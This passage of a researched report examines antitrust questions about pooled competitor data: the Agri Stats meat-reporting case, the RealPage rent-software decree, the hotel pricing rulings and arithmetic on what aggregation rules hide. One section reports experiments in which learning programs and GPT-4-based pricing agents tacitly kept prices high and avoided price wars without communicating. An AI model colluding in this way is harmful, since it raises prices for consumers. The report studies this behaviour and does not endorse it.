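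Sanderson Farms also looked for places where its own prices were below the Agri Stats figure. In December 2012, an executive there reported more than $18 million in price increases over six months and told the sales team to ask contract customers for higher prices on "any other items deficient in Agri Stats". Sales executives at Tyson and the pork company Smithfield testified that they knew of no case in which their companies had used the reports to cut a price.

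Feed grain also became much more expensive between 2010 and 2012, so Tyson's 20 percent increase doesn't show by itself that the reports raised prices. The emails are better evidence, because they show sales staff using a national average to choose which prices to raise.

Industry totals could also guide output. In 2009, the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors that the company had no reason to expand, because information from Agri Stats "tells me that nobody's going to ramp up". That decision required him to know only that the industry as a whole wasn't expanding.

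### The government's estimates

The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, tested whether processors used the chicken sales reports only to raise prices. Some prices are unusually high or low by chance, and in a competitive market both kinds should drift back toward the average at about the same rate. Rysman took the ten products at each end of the reports' ranking by "economic impact" and checked how their prices changed over the next one and two months. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price flagged as low as they were to cut one flagged as high.

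This pattern would push the average up. But when costs are rising, sellers raise prices more often than they cut them, even without a report. The strength of the result therefore depends on how well Rysman's regression accounted for rising costs, which the impact statement describes in little detail.

Rysman also estimated how prices changed when reporting started or stopped, after accounting for other influences on them.

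| Market | What changed | Estimated effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Pork | Processors stopped taking part | Fell by up to 14.7% |
| Turkey | Processors stopped taking part | Fell by up to 13.6% |
| Bacon | Reporting began | Rose by more than 20% |
| Bacon | Reporting ended | Fell by about 8.6% |

The pork and turkey figures are the largest effects he found. Agri Stats paused those reports in late 2019 because private plaintiffs were suing, and a price-fixing lawsuit could have made processors more careful even if the reports had continued. A few months later, the pandemic disrupted meatpacking plants and restaurants, which makes the effect of the pause harder to isolate.

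Bacon is a better test because prices rose when the reports began and fell when they ended. But the fall reversed only part of the rise. A $100 price that rises by 20 percent and then falls by 8.6 percent ends up at about $110. Either part of the increase had another cause, or processors kept some of it after the reports ended.

### Agri Stats' answer

No court has decided whether these estimates are right. Agri Stats tried to exclude the government economist's testimony and argued that enforcers had no evidence for their claims after more than a decade of looking at its reports, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Agri Stats, Inc*. In February 2026, Judge John Tunheim declined to decide the case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties settled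 on May 7, eleven days before trial was due to start.

Agri Stats' lead lawyer, Justin Bernick, told Neeley (2026), in *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case*, that the company would have won the case. Its president, Eric Scholer, says that chicken prices have fallen significantly since Agri Stats was founded and that consumers can buy several times as much chicken. In MLex's *Agri Stats president says reports have helped drive down costs* (2026), he credits the reports with helping companies expand production and cut costs.

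A processor that learns its feed costs are unusually high can look for the reason, and buyers may benefit if it becomes more efficient. The government accepts that sharing can help weaker firms catch up, but adds that firms have less reason to innovate if rivals can quickly copy them. This defense is more convincing for the cost reports than for a sales report that shows how much a processor could earn by charging more. The long-term fall in prices doesn't settle whether the reports helped buyers, because prices might have fallen further without them.

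A separate lawsuit by turkey buyers has produced a ruling more favorable to the industry. The buyers accused processors of fixing prices, which is automatically illegal, and argued that sharing data through Agri Stats was a separate violation. To win on the data-sharing claim, they had to show under the *rule of reason* that the sharing harmed competition. Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed that claim against all five processors whose motions he was considering, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of July 7, 2026. Price-fixing claims against Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage will go to trial, although the judge called the evidence "far from overwhelming", according to Law360's *Butterball 2 More Head For Ill. Turkey Price Fix Trials*.

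The dismissal is a setback for the government's theory, because the buyers needed only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree with them. But it covers only turkey, rests on evidence from different plaintiffs and doesn't bind the Minnesota court handling the government's case.

### Would it have worked without names?

The Agri Stats case can't show what effect anonymous averages would have had, because the reports usually identified the companies and plants that took part. Many processors also worked out whose data was in the unnamed rows.

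A Butterball employee claimed to be able to identify the companies in one ranking "with 100% certainty". Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often printed figures to four decimal places. Once he had identified a plant in one report, he could look for the same number in others. Tyson held regular meetings to analyze pork prices from plants it had identified and called this its "naming process".

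When reporting stopped, processors simultaneously lost the averages, the ranks, the lists of participants, the plant data and the consultants who advised them on prices. Rysman's estimates for pork and turkey therefore can't separate the effect of the averages from the effect of the names. His test of the chicken sales reports comes closer, since it concerns prices that those reports flagged as high or low. But the processors in that test knew who their competitors were, which may have made them more willing to raise prices.

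The Justice Department maintains that shared data can harm competition without naming rivals. In its impact statement, it warns that even averages and anonymized data may make the market easier to observe. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), filed in the turkey buyers' case in March, argues that exchanges of sensitive information can harm competition even when they don't contain individual competitors' figures. The theory and the emails make this plausible, but the case provides no measurement of the effect.

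### What the settlement changes

The proposed settlement is a *consent decree*, which becomes a binding order once the court enters it. On May 18, 2026, the court ordered Agri Stats to follow its terms in the meantime. The public could comment until August 4, after which the judge must decide whether the decree is in the public interest. Courts give the government a lot of leeway in this review. As of early December, there was no report that the judge had entered the decree.

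| | Before the settlement | Under the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Prices by product | Average, top-quarter average, rank and extra revenue | No sales reports from Agri Stats, though its subsidiary may publish average prices |
| Production, cost and labor | Often listed plant by plant | Mostly totals, averages and averages for each quarter of the industry |
| Participants | Usually named | Neither named nor counted |
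| Age of the data | 6 to 13 days in weekly reports, 30 to 60 in monthly ones | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days since any production decision |
| Who can buy reports | Processors that contribute data | Nearly all reports open to anyone in the United States |

In reports that cover at least half of a market segment's sales, each total or average must include at least three processors, and none may supply more than 70 percent of the data. An average for one quarter of the industry must cover at least three facilities. These limits are much looser than those in the safety zone for information exchanges that US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023. That safety zone called for at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25 percent of any figure.

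The decree's exceptions let Agri Stats publish unnamed figures from individual facilities in certain reports on feed and related production data, if the processors agree. Agri Stats may also keep a report on operating profits that includes how sales affect them, and may show each processor which quarter of the industry it falls in. A processor could therefore still learn that its sales contribute less to its profits than its competitors' sales do, but not which products are responsible.

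Agri Stats' subsidiary, Express Markets, Inc. (EMI), may continue to publish national average chicken prices. The government allows this because EMI's reports are less detailed, don't name contributors and are available to buyers as well as processors. Before EMI adds a product category, it must normally show that at least five processors make the product, that none accounts for more than half of the product's sales and that three meat buyers have asked for it. EMI also can't compare a processor's price with the average, rank the processor or estimate what it would earn by charging more.

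The decree lasts ten years, and a monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for up to seven. Private settlements add restrictions. Martin (2026) reports in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* that chicken consumers asked a court in August to approve a settlement that would end some sales reports and market forecasts.

### What critics say

Lee Hepner, a lawyer for the antitrust campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, calls the settlement "a slap on the wrist" that requires Agri Stats to be "a bit more discreet" in the group's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). An antitrust attorney quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* (2026) predicts even higher prices for chicken, turkey and pork. The government replies that the settlement achieves "all or substantially all" of what it could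 have won at trial.

Some of the campaign group's criticisms don't match the decree. The decree bans Agri Stats from issuing sales reports, although the group says the company may continue to issue them. The monitor can investigate violations of the ban on price advice and the court can punish them, though the group says nobody can enforce that ban. The group's complaint about the lack of a trial is stronger, because a settlement without findings leaves the central question unanswered for every other industry that pools data.

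The group also objects that processors could get around the decree by posting sensitive information publicly, and Denmark's experience suggests that this deserves attention. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would use them to bargain. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and attributed this to weaker competition between sellers. Giving buyers the same information corrects their disadvantage in negotiations, but it doesn't stop sellers from watching each other.

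Unlike the Danish figures, EMI's don't name companies. But a processor that buys EMI's report can subtract its own price from the national average to get the comparison that the decree forbids EMI to print.

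## What do pricing systems learn from competitors' pooled data?

A pricing system can learn from competitors' pooled data how customers respond to a higher price, and it can also take account of what competitors are charging now. Either can change the price it recommends without anyone looking at a competitor's figures. Rent-setting software, for example, uses many landlords' records to propose a rent for one building, whereas a chicken processor had to read its Agri Stats reports and decide how to respond.

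### From many leases to one rent

RealPage is the largest provider of pricing software for US apartment buildings. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, draw on records in the programs that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, these records include rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' replies and expected vacancies. A third product, LRO, uses data that landlords type in themselves.

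AIRM relies on three trained models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. AIRM combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand in the building, then recommends a rent for each group of similar apartments.

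An invented example shows how competitors' data can affect a rent through training alone. A tenant pays $2,000 a month and the lease is about to end. If the tenant leaves, the landlord loses $3,000 to repairs and an empty month, then lets the apartment for $2,000 again. If the tenant accepts an increase of x dollars a month, the landlord avoids that loss and earns an extra 12x over the year. The best increase is the one that maximizes

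r(x) · (12x + 3,000)

where r(x) is the chance that the tenant renews. At the old rent, 70 percent of tenants would renew. From a few dozen of its own renewals, the landlord estimates that every extra $10 lowers that share by 2 percentage points, which makes the best increase $50. But a model trained on many landlords' renewals puts the drop at only 1.5 points for every $10, which makes the best increase $108.

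One number learned from other companies' tenants more than doubled the rent increase, even though the software used none of those companies' rents when it set the price. Pooled data could also have lowered the increase. If it had shown a drop of 2.5 points for every $10, the best increase would have been $15.

The software can also use competitors' data when it calculates a price. The government alleged that RealPage's software would not recommend a rent below the range shown in competing buildings' records for similar apartments, but could recommend one above it. Suppose that range is $1,900 to $2,200, and the software would otherwise recommend $1,850 half the time and $2,250 the other half, for an average of $2,050. The floor would raise the $1,850 recommendations to $1,900, which would raise the average to $2,075.

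A new building has too little history for these calculations, so RealPage could use data from another building or an invented demand curve instead. If two competing buildings borrow the same data, their recommended rents will tend to move together, even if neither building receives the other's data.

### The allegations and RealPage's answer

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage's pricing software, and that using the software as designed aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, alleging that honest competitors couldn't match its store of confidential data.

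The main allegation concerned RealPage's pricing software, which the Department of Justice says the company trained and ran on landlords' nonpublic data. The alleged sharing also included landlords' discussions of pricing strategy at RealPage's user meetings, and phone calls and emails in which RealPage and landlords collected competitors' figures. In the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments, according to allegations by North Carolina's attorney general reported by WSOC-TV.

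RealPage maintains that the data it used was aggregated and anonymized, and that using it led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, says the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions" (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). The company settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

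Anonymization is a weak answer to these allegations. In the renewal example, the landlord would raise the rent by $108 even if no one could trace the training records to their owners. For periods of weak demand, the rent studies partly support the claim about lower rents.

### What the decree takes out

The table shows the main limits that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) places on competitors' nonpublic data.

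| Limit | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| No competitors' nonpublic data at runtime | Their current signed rents, private discounts and vacancies | Public data, and patterns learned in training |
| Training data at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Recent changes in the market and the terms of current leases | Habits that change slowly, such as how tenants respond to increases |
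| Nonpublic rents may train only the model that predicts renewals after an offer | Average market rents and a building's rank among its competitors | Tenants' sensitivity to renewal rents |
| No geographic effects narrower than a state | Differences between cities or neighborhoods | Differences between states |

RealPage must retrain its models where necessary, so it can't keep parameters learned from data it may no longer use. But the 12-month rule would change little in the renewal example. If tenants respond to increases as they did 18 months ago, a model trained on old records will still find a drop of 1.5 points for every $10 increase, and the software will still recommend an extra $108. The rule is much more effective for information that goes out of date, such as which competing buildings will have empty apartments next month.

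The geographic limit blurs local differences but does not always remove them. If 80 percent of a state's training records come from one city where demand is 10 percent above normal, and demand elsewhere in the state is normal, the statewide effect is 8 percent, close to the city's figure. The Justice Department considers harm unlikely because states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint, but the decree's definition of "States" includes the District of Columbia, which is much smaller than its own metropolitan area. Any future model trained on competitors' nonpublic data may identify only nationwide effects.

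Deleting the location column may not be enough to comply with the decree, which also bars models that can identify local effects by other means. A model might infer a city from building age, size and lease dates together, much as models in the two-party experiments reflected a gender split after the researchers removed the gender column.

The ban on showing landlords each other's data is stricter. It applies "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", with a narrow exception for old survey data. RealPage would therefore break the decree by showing a landlord an anonymous average of competitors' signed rents in its pricing software, but not by making a recommendation based on what a model had learned from those competitors' old renewals. Allowing that recommendation fits poorly with the Justice Department's principle that firms shouldn't base prices on insight from competitors'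 nonpublic data, because the $108 increase depends on that kind of insight.

There are also two exceptions at runtime. For a building with less than two years of history, RealPage may use another owner's data if the building's own owner has nothing comparable, but only data from outside the building's metropolitan area. It may also keep using survey data collected before September 30, 2024. RealPage can still use public data, including asking rents and anything a landlord tells someone who plausibly presents themselves as a prospective renter, which seems to allow the use of secret shoppers.

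Other terms cover how the software uses its data. Landlords must be able to reject a recommendation, and RealPage can't reward them for accepting one. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations fall as far below the market range as they can rise above it. If the software accepts recommendations automatically, each landlord must set its own conditions for acceptance.

### Where the cases stand

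A federal judge in North Carolina has approved the proposed decree, Dixon (2026) reported on May 19, 2026, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. It lasts seven years from the date the court entered it, but the government can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and the government can inspect the software's code.

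Before the settlement was approved, the Justice Department answered eight public comments (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). It told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favors stronger enforcement (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026).

A later settlement has a stricter rule on training. In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed a decree for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers it had sued. Willow Bridge has its own pricing software, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar it from training that software on rents, discounts or occupancy rates pooled from different owners, however old the data is. But the company could still use any product that meets the looser terms of the RealPage decree.

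RealPage still faces other lawsuits. It argued that the federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the court has since let the states proceed against RealPage and three landlords. In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge canceled the March 29, 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

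Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements did not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

### What happened to rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) worked out from public sources which property managers had adopted pricing software and when, then combined this with rent and occupancy data from 2005 to 2019. Compared with other buildings in the same market, buildings with the software raised rents more and accepted more empty apartments when demand was strong, and cut rents more and filled more apartments when demand was weak. RealPage's claim about lower rents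 and fewer vacancies is therefore right for downturns but not for booms.

Software that responds faster to demand could produce this pattern without any coordination, so Calder-Wang and Kim also tested whether landlords set rents to maximize either their own profit or the combined profit of all landlords with the same software. For each explanation, they calculated what landlords' costs would have to be for the observed rents to maximize profit under that explanation. If the explanation is right, the calculated costs shouldn't vary with features of competing buildings that have no effect on a landlord's own costs.

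The test favored joint profit maximization. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination raised rents on about 4.2 million apartments by an average of $25 a month, or roughly $1.3 billion a year in total.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers reached a much higher figure in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (December 2024). It estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings with the software $3.8 billion in 2023, an average of $70 a month, with a higher average of $181 in Atlanta. The Council used a similar model but assumed that landlords coordinated and calculated how much this would add to rents. Its figures therefore estimate the harm if landlords coordinated, and are not separate evidence that they did.

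Calder-Wang and Kim's test is better evidence of coordination, but it depends on their model of how renters choose between buildings. If the model overstates how readily renters would move, ordinary markups will look like coordination. Landlords that bought the software may also have differed from others in ways the data doesn't record. And the test treats coordination as maximizing combined profit, which is an extreme form of it for landlords who could reject any recommendation.

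Neither study separates the effect of pooled data from that of a shared algorithm. Landlords who use the same software might charge more because it used their competitors' confidential data, gave them all the same price floors, or led them to accept more empty apartments. Any of these could produce rents that look coordinated.

Comparing RealPage's products may not isolate the effect of competitors' data. Unlike AIRM and YieldStar, LRO didn't automatically draw on competitors' records, but the Justice Department says the data landlords typed into it has also included nonpublic information. Comparing rents before and after the decree is also difficult, because RealPage had the same 180-day deadline to stop using competitors' data at runtime and to change its price floors. If rents fall, researchers will have trouble telling which change was responsible.

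### Pricing agents that see only public prices

Experiments with simulated markets show that pricing programs can keep prices high without any confidential data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues had two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs started with no information about the market and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. Before each decision, each program received only the prices that both had charged in the previous round.

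Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a single owner of both products would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the programs earned:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the programs do as well as a monopolist. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. In the main version of the experiment, Δ fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, although nobody had told the programs to punish price cuts. Both then returned to high prices over several rounds.

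This learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, or centuries at one price change a day. Language models need far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a similar simulated market. Each agent could see past prices and its own sales and profits, but couldn't communicate with the other. The agents soon settled on prices well above the competitive level.

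The wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. Some instructions warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while others reminded agents that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents given the first kind charged more, though both groups set prices above the competitive level. The agents' written plans also mentioned avoiding price wars, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices high.

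In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German gas stations, which must report their prices to a public database. Stations that appeared to adopt pricing software earned higher margins only if they had local competitors. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both appeared to adopt it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations changed prices, so the study can't show whether competitors used the same vendor or whether a vendor pooled their data.

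A perfect safeguard on shared data would therefore not be enough to keep prices competitive. Under differential privacy or a ban on competitors' records, firms could still see public prices, and the simulated firms needed no other information about each other. Regulators would also have to look at what the software does with public prices, for example by testing whether it punishes price cuts. Some terms of the RealPage decree, such as the one on price floors, already deal with the software's behavior.

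Limits on private data can still be useful despite these results. The simulated firms saw every competitor's actual price immediately, whereas landlords in a real city see asking rents. If a landlord advertises an apartment for $2,100 a month but privately offers one tenant a free month on a one-year lease, the real rent is $1,925. Competitors can't respond to that discount unless they learn about it. Pooling signed leases gives the software data on such discounts, which brings the market closer to the experiments' conditions. Real cities also have many more landlords than these simulations had firms, and adding even one or two firms weakened collusion considerably.

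### Two hotel rulings

US courts have focused more on whether software uses competitors' confidential data than on whether anyone can read that data. Federal appeals courts reached opposite results in two recent cases that hotel guests brought over Cendyn's software. In both, the guests said hotels accepted about 90 percent of the software's recommendations.

| | Las Vegas Strip (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
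|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of data | No allegation that Cendyn pooled hotels' confidential data or shared it among them | Software processed each hotel's current private prices and occupancy along with its competitors' |
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's separate license agreement helped raise prices | The hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
| Result | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Dismissal reversed, July 2026 |

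Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) compared the software to a market research firm. Several hotels might learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late and all charge for a later checkout, but they would still have every reason to compete. The guests who sued had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, so the court considered only each hotel's separate license for the software. In a footnote, the court said the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

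The district court in the Atlantic City case had also found no allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. Holland & Knight (2026) quote the court's criticism of the plaintiffs' "linguistic equivocation" on this point. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit read the complaint differently. The plaintiffs, who were hotel guests, had alleged that each hotel knew the recommendations it received were based on competitors' private data as well as its own. The Third Circuit held that they didn't have to explain how the algorithm worked before they could get evidence from the vendor.

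The court also found the hotels' prices suspicious. Casino hotels also earn money when their guests gamble, so falling occupancy should have led at least some of them to cut rates. Instead, the complaint alleges that the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more. The court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. That seems too strong, since consumer prices rose about 14 percent over those years and one of the hotels, Hard Rock, didn't follow the pattern. In the Las Vegas case, Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel choosing higher profits over higher occupancy.

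Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the Third Circuit the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The conflict between the courts is narrower than their opposite results suggest, partly because the claims on appeal were different. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* attributes the different results to whether the guests plausibly alleged that the software mixed competitors' private data.

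The Third Circuit objected to software that lets each hotel benefit from competitors' private information through its recommended price. A hotel can benefit this way without ever seeing a competitor's figures. Neither court asked whether a hotel could identify its competitors in the data, and removing names or encrypting the records during processing would probably not resolve the Third Circuit's objection. Because the complaint describes current data, the Third Circuit had no reason to decide whether software trained on old data, but run without any from competitors, would be lawful.

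The Third Circuit made no finding about how Cendyn's software works, and it cited research on both sides of the economic question. One of those studies, by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, found that better forecasts can make collusion harder, because each firm is more tempted to undercut the others when it expects customers to pay high prices. The Atlantic City guests can now seek evidence of what the software did with the hotels' data, and they will need more than allegations to win.

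According to Morrison Foerster, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, advised companies in September 2026 to find out what data goes into their pricing tools, where the results go and whether the tools pool competitors' nonpublic information. He also noted that the hotel ruling was an early decision in a civil case, and that in a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

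## Do rules on the number, share and age of contributions work?

Rules on the number, share and age of contributions hide some facts about individual firms, but they don't stop firms from using pooled data to weaken competition. A cap on each firm's share can hide its price quite well in a single report, and a minimum number of contributors adds little further protection. A minimum age for the data hides a firm's current price but not its habits. US regulators relied on all three rules for about thirty years, dropped them in 2023 and are now considering whether to bring them back.

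### The safety zone

The rules began with hospitals. In 1993 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, issued *Department of Justice and FTC Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* (1993). One of its six statements covered hospitals that exchange information about prices and costs. In a 1996 revision for health care providers in general, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge a survey of prices or wages, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if it met these conditions:

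- A third party, such as a consultant or trade association, ran the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers supplied data for each published statistic.
- No provider's data made up more than 25 percent of a statistic, by weight.
- Nobody who received the results could identify a particular provider's prices or pay.

Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbor or *safety zone*. A survey outside the zone could still be legal, but the agencies would weigh its harm to competition against its benefits. According to the Department of Justice's copy of the 1996 statements, providers could jointly give buyers current fee information, as long as anything that competing providers could see was more than three months old.

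Unlike the others, the last condition in the list describes a result rather than a method, so a survey could meet every numerical limit and still fall outside the zone if a hospital could work out a rival's prices from it. But the statement doesn't specify how close an estimate has to be to count as working out a price, or whether a reader may combine several reports, so companies could check little besides the numerical limits.

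Other industries adopted the rules too. According to *To Share or Not to Share* (Vote, Lange and colleagues, 2023), the FTC applied them generally in a 2014 statement, and the Justice Department cited them in guidance for human resources staff.

### Why the agencies withdrew it

The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements on February 3, 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, had explained the decision a day earlier in a speech, *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers* (Mekki, 2023). The FTC also withdrew them that July.

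Mekki objected to each of the main conditions. She said that an exchange through a third party can do as much harm as a direct one, and sometimes more, and that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable. In her view, having five contributors does not guarantee safety, especially if together they hold much of the market. She also said that in some industries algorithms can learn about a competitor's strategy from large amounts of "stale," "aggregated" data.

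Her evidence was strongest on the number of contributors. She cited a 1921 Supreme Court case in which 365 lumber firms shared production and sales data, and the department's own complaint that at least 15 poultry processors had exchanged wage information. She also quoted a 2001 ruling by Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals court judge, about 14 oil and petrochemical companies that shared pay data. Sotomayor reasoned that a large group may need a data exchange to coordinate, which a few firms can do without one. A larger number of contributors therefore hides each firm better, but it isn't evidence that the exchange is harmless.

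Mekki cited nothing for her claim about algorithms and old averages. The studies in her next footnote concern pricing algorithms that lead to higher prices, which is a different problem. The 2001 case involved companies that could break averages down again, but it predates modern machine learning. Mekki also said that harmful conduct can satisfy "many if not all" of the zone's conditions, but she didn't name an exchange that satisfied all of them. Agri Stats probably isn't an example, since American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) judges that it operated outside the zone.

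The attacks on census tables and jointly trained models make Mekki's claim plausible, but none was tried on a three-month-old average over five firms. We can use arithmetic to work out what such an average reveals.

### What a cap on shares hides

Suppose a vendor publishes the average price of a product, weighted by sales. Every firm knows the others' market shares and that all prices lie between 90 and 110. The published average is 101. One contributor, the observer, has 20 percent of sales and charges 100. Its price contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the average, so its rivals' prices contribute the other 81.

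The first pool has two rivals, with 70 and 10 percent of sales. The small one charges between 90 and 110, so it contributes between 9 and 11 to the weighted average. That leaves between 70 and 72 for the large one, so its price must lie between 70/0.7 = 100 and 72/0.7 ≈ 102.9. A single report has narrowed the range of possible prices for the large rival from 20 to less than 3.

In the second pool, the four rivals have shares of 25, 25, 15 and 15 percent. To estimate the price of one 25 percent firm, the observer has to subtract the contribution of the other three, which is between 49.5 and 60.5. That leaves between 20.5 and 31.5 for the firm, which implies a price between 82 and 126. The observer already knew that the price was between 90 and 110, so the report doesn't narrow that range.

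The table adds a pool that just meets the test for new product categories at Agri Stats' subsidiary, EMI.

| Rule that the pool just satisfies | Shares (the observer has 20%) | Possible prices of the largest firm |
|---|---|---|
| Three contributors, none above 70% | 70, 20, 10 | 100 to 102.9 |
| Five contributors, none above 50% | 50, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 96 to 108 |
| Five contributors, none above 25% | 25, 25, 20, 15, 15 | 90 to 110 |

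The first row gives the limits in the proposed Agri Stats decree. It would ban Agri Stats' sales reports, so the published average would be a wage or feed cost instead of a price, but the calculation is the same.

Before the observer applies its prior knowledge of the target's price, the width of the range it can calculate is

(width of the known price range) × (combined share of the remaining firms) / (target's share)

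In the first pool this is 20 × 10/70, or about 2.9, and in the second it is 20 × 55/25, or 44. If no firm exceeds 25 percent, the observer and its target together hold at most half the market, so the remaining firms hold at least twice the target's share. The 25 percent cap is therefore a sensible defense against a single contributor trying to learn about another.

The minimum number of contributors matters much less. Replacing the 10 percent firm in the first pool with ten 1 percent firms raises the number of contributors to 12, but the observer can still place the largest firm's price between 100 and 102.9. A pool with shares of 25, 25, 25, 24 and 1 percent meets both the old number rule and the old share rule. But if the three largest firms told each other their prices, they could narrow the 24 percent firm's price to a range of less than 1.

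Even the 25 percent cap doesn't hide a firm completely. In the second pool, the observer can't rule out any price if the published average is between 97 and 103. But if the average were 106, each 25 percent firm would have to charge at least 102. An average near the middle also makes some prices more likely than others. An observer who considered all prices between 90 and 110 equally likely, and the firms' prices independent, would guess 100 for a 25 percent firm before seeing the average and about 101.5 after seeing an average of 101.

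The cap does nothing to hide the rivals' average, which the observer can calculate in all three pools as 81/0.8 = 101.25. The observer then knows that it charges less than its rivals do on average. Agri Stats' customers allegedly used this kind of comparison to raise prices.

### What else the observer can use

The safety zone applied to each statistic separately, but firms can keep every report they receive. Suppose a customer tells the observer that one firm with a 25 percent weight in the average has raised its price and the others haven't. If the average rises from 101 in one report to 102 in the next, the firm raised its price by 1/0.25 = 4.

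Changes in sales can also reveal a price. Suppose one of the firms with a 15 percent share wins a contract and its share rises to 20 percent, while all prices and the other firms' sales stay the same. The average price falls from 101 to 100.8. Giving this firm five percentage points more weight lowered the average by 0.2, so its price must be 0.2/0.05 = 4 below the other firms' average. Its price is therefore 101 − 0.85 × 4 = 97.6. Both reports meet the old zone's limits on number and share. If prices stayed the same through four reports with sufficiently different shares, the observer could usually solve for all four rivals' prices.

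In practice, prices rarely stay constant for that long, and rounding also helps. If the vendor rounded both averages to whole numbers, each would be 101, and the observer could learn nothing about the 15 percent firm's price from the change in shares.

Cost data can narrow the range of prices a rival might be charging, even without a price report. If a firm estimates from a cost report that a rival spends about 80 on each unit, and firms in the industry usually add 20 to 30 percent to their costs, the rival probably charges between 96 and 104.

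The observer can narrow the range further by modeling its rivals' behavior. Suppose it trains a model on years of old reports, its own sales records and public costs. The model predicts that the other three rivals in the second pool charge a weighted average of 100, with an error of at most 1. Those three then account for between 54.45 and 55.55 of the published average, so the remaining 25 percent firm charges between 101.8 and 106.2. The cost estimate lowers the upper limit to 104. The resulting range, 101.8 to 104, is narrower than the range for the 70 percent firm in the first pool, even though the second pool obeys the much stricter cap.

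This result depends on the model's accuracy. If its predictions could be off by as much as 3, the combined range would be 97.4 to 104. A model that can predict three rivals within 1 may also predict the fourth without the average. The average is therefore most useful when one firm has departed from its usual behavior, but the observer would have to know which one. Nobody seems to have tested how accurate such predictions are with real competitors' data, and a three-month delay would make the predictions harder.

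### What the age of data hides

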